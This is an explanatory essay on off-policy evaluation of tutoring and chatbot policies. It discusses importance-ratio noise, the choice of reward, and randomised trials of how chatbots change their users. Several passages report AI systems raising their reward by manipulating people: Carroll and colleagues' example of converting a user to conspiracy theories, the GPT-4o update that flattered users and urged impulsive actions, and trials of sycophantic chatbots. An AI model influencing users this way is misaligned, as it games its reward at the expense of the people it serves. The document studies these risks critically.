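In a tutoring program that picks each student's exercises, the simplest choice is to treat one student's day as an episode. Monday's exercises affect Tuesday's performance, so successive days form the pairs that OPEN needs. But one student produces few pairs, and would need more than five years of daily study to produce the 2,000 episodes used in the paper's simulations. Pooling many students' records would give more usable pairs, but only if the same rule describes how all the students change.

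On a large platform, the operator might instead treat every session as an episode, whoever the user is. Each session then changes only one user among many. If there are 10,000 users and a session of clickbait lowers one user's later rewards by 2%, the average over all users falls by 0.0002%, which is far too little to detect in noisy estimates. If an episode is a whole day for the entire platform, a policy's effect is large enough to see, but the importance ratio becomes unusable because it multiplies the fractions for every action the platform took with all 10,000 users.

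The tutoring program must also record the probability of each exercise when it chooses one. If it always picks the top-ranked exercise, every other exercise has a probability of zero, and nobody can use the log to evaluate a policy that would choose differently. The program doesn't need to record the probabilities of the students' answers, because these depend on the student in the same way under either policy and so cancel out of the ratio. If a teacher sometimes overrules the program, calculating the ratio requires the probability of the teacher's choice, which nobody knows.

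The reward can be anything logged for each episode, such as correct answers, minutes of study or a rating. Students who quit are a problem because their logs stop instead of showing low rewards. The operator has to decide what return to enter for the missing days, or the data will cover only the days when students showed up.

Under Assumption 1, past performance is enough to predict future performance. Two students may both score 80% today, one after cramming last night and the other after a month of regular practice, but the crammer will probably forget more by next week. Several past scores might tell them apart, since the crammer's record has a sudden jump.

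A loss of trust can be harder to detect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait raises a user's engagement at first but erodes trust in later recommendations. OPEN can detect the decline if the user clicks a little less each day, as it does with the robot's wear. But if the user clicks as often as ever and then deletes the app, the log contains no sign of the problem beforehand, as with the motor that runs normally until it breaks.

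### Why a chatbot's text makes the ratios unstable

A chatbot writes its replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is an action with its own probability. The ratio for a 300-token reply is therefore the product of 300 token ratios. The effective sample size, a common measure of how much data is left after weighting, is the number of episodes divided by the average squared ratio. Suppose two chatbots are so similar that each token's ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, independently of the others. The average squared ratio for a reply is then 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20, so 2,000 replies have an effective sample size of about 100. OPEN's second stage multiplies the ratios of two successive episodes, which raises the average to about 390 and reduces the effective sample size to about five.

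Treating a whole reply as one action doesn't help, because its probability is the same product. Having several replies in an episode makes the problem worse. Chandak acknowledges that his methods inherit this weakness from importance sampling, whose mean squared error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The operator could define the actions more coarsely. Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether a user talks to the old or new version of a chatbot, and the operator wants to know what would happen if the new version ran every day. The ratio is then 2 on days with the new version and 0 on other days, however long the replies are. OPEN's second stage would use only pairs of days when the new version ran on both, about a quarter of all pairs. This is workable, but it exposes users to the new version on half of all days, and avoiding such exposure was a main reason for using off-policy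 evaluation.

### When a policy changes what users reward

Even if OPEN predicted reward perfectly, a deeper problem would remain, because a policy can raise its reward by changing the people who give it.

Carroll and colleagues model an AI system whose reward depends on a person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions) and whose actions can change that state. In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first earns a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. Ten steps earn a total of 800, but they are worth −1,000 by Bob's original preferences.

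If each step is an episode, this example satisfies Assumption 1. The policy of always showing conspiracy theories has a performance of −100 with the original Bob and 100 with the converted one, so its performance is enough to identify his state. These are ideal conditions for forecasting, and an accurate ten-step forecast would favour converting him.

Changing the length of the forecast, L, doesn't solve the problem. The conspiracy policy loses 100 over one step and comes out ahead only from the third step on, so a short forecast would rule it out. But a short forecast would also make clickbait look good, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues show that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for unwanted influence.

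Someone therefore has to decide whether to count Bob's original preferences or his new ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a value judgement that the mathematics alone may not settle, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, the conspiracy theories could be replaced by lessons in a difficult subject that a student dislikes at first and later loves. This kind of influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

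They compare eight ways of making the decision and find weaknesses in all of them. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can lock in views the person would otherwise have outgrown. Scoring by final preferences places no limit on how the system may change them. A more cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could reach, but in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that rule.

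These arguments are mainly about training, in which a system searches for the policy with the highest reward. OPEN only scores a policy it is given. But an operator who scores fifty policies with OPEN and deploys the one with the highest score is also searching, and may end up with the policy that does most to make users easier to please.

Something similar happened with user approval in 2025, although OPEN was not involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update generally looked good in offline evaluations (tests on prepared datasets, not off-policy evaluation) and did well in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that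 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users liked it. It started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A forecast of future ratings would cover a longer period, but it would still favour flattery if flattered users kept giving high ratings. The update was live for only a few days, so it is better evidence about the choice of reward than about Assumption 1.

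### Measuring reward where the agent has less influence

One way to address this difficulty is to choose a reward that the agent can't easily affect. For a tutor, that could be students' scores on a later test they take without help.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. The students then took exams without AI.

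| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Unaided exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Both AI systems look much better than textbooks if the reward is practice scores, but GPT Base is the worst of the three if the reward is unaided exam scores. OPEN could estimate either reward accurately, so an operator who had picked the wrong one could not tell from OPEN's accuracy.

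Unaided tests have drawbacks too. They take time, so a log would contain fewer of them. Weighting a test at the end of an episode requires the importance ratio for every action before it, so per-decision importance sampling no longer reduces the noise. And a tutor can still drill its students for one particular test.

Some students may also skip the test, as happened in *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak et al., 2024), a field experiment that Chandak co-authored at Stanford. The experiment offered GPT-4 to a random 60% of 5,831 students in a free online coding course. Nine days later, all students could take an optional exam. Of those with access to GPT-4, 44.1% took it, compared with 48.4% of the others. Homework completion fell by a similar amount.

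Only 14.2% of the students offered access to GPT-4 used it before the exam. Nie and colleagues estimate that using it raised these students' exam scores by 6.86 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.30 to 14.13. The gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the estimate assumes that the offer affected scores only through use of GPT-4. In countries with low human development, the offer seemed to increase exam participation from 27.5% to 42.3%, but this comparison covers just 180 students and was also not significant after correction.

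The comparison of scores depends on how an analyst treats missing exams. Among students who took the exam, those with access to GPT-4 averaged 87.0 and the others 86.1. If each missing exam counts as zero, the averages are 38.4 and 41.7, and the offer appears harmful. Nie and colleagues reject this method because absent students would almost certainly have scored above zero. Anyone using OPEN to evaluate a tutor would face the same choice whenever a student missed the exam.

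A log of the chats alone would also have been misleading. Of the students who used GPT-4, 62.4% took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who had access but didn't use it. But students who had attended more classes were also more likely to try the tool, and those who didn't use it left no chats to analyse. To capture the drop in participation, the log would have to record the offer of access as an action.

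### How chatbot users change over weeks

Several randomised trials have followed chatbot users for longer. None tests OPEN, but they provide evidence on whether a policy changes its users and whether those changes are regular enough to forecast.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The researchers reset the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbots kept no information from earlier ones. The users themselves had changed, and how much they changed depended on the policy, so the change was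 at least partly active.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A log of the conversations would not contain this difference. Users might not correct for it by choosing a different chatbot, since 54.6% of the 500 people in a separate study chose the sycophantic one after trying all three.

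Some changes are steady enough to forecast. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, with some versions behaving more like a friend than others. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendlier versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the lead would disappear a little after the thirtieth session. A one-day trial would not show the lead shrinking, but a method that forecasts from past performance could plausibly predict it.

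Attachment was less predictable. People were sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and earlier ratings alone would not have predicted it. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of friendliness on emotional or social health. An operator would therefore choose a friendlier chatbot if the reward were attachment, but would have no reason to if it were health.

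Some changes in users don't depend on the policy. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, using either a standard version or one of two personalised versions. Repeated exposure had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of using one from changes that would have happened anyway. When two policies change people in much the same way, OPEN's second correction adds noise for little benefit.

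Delayed effects are a bigger threat to Assumption 1. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the intervention ended. Feelings of competence and autonomy were about 0.18 standard deviations higher in that group at the follow-up, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the fourteen days. If these effects were delayed, people with similar scores on day fourteen later differed because of how long they had gone without AI assistants, and a forecast based only on those scores would miss this.

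The later differences may have a simpler explanation than a delayed effect, because the fourteen-day group also reported using less AI during the follow-up period. Only 442 of the 625 participants completed the follow-up. However, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. That would fit an influence that builds up over a longer period than a few weeks of logs would cover.

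Not every trial has found an effect. In one described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss effects of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the social effects that Ibrahim and Zhao and their colleagues measured. OPEN would also have trouble detecting effects this small, because it would have to estimate them from ordinary logs, and the importance ratios add noise to its estimates.
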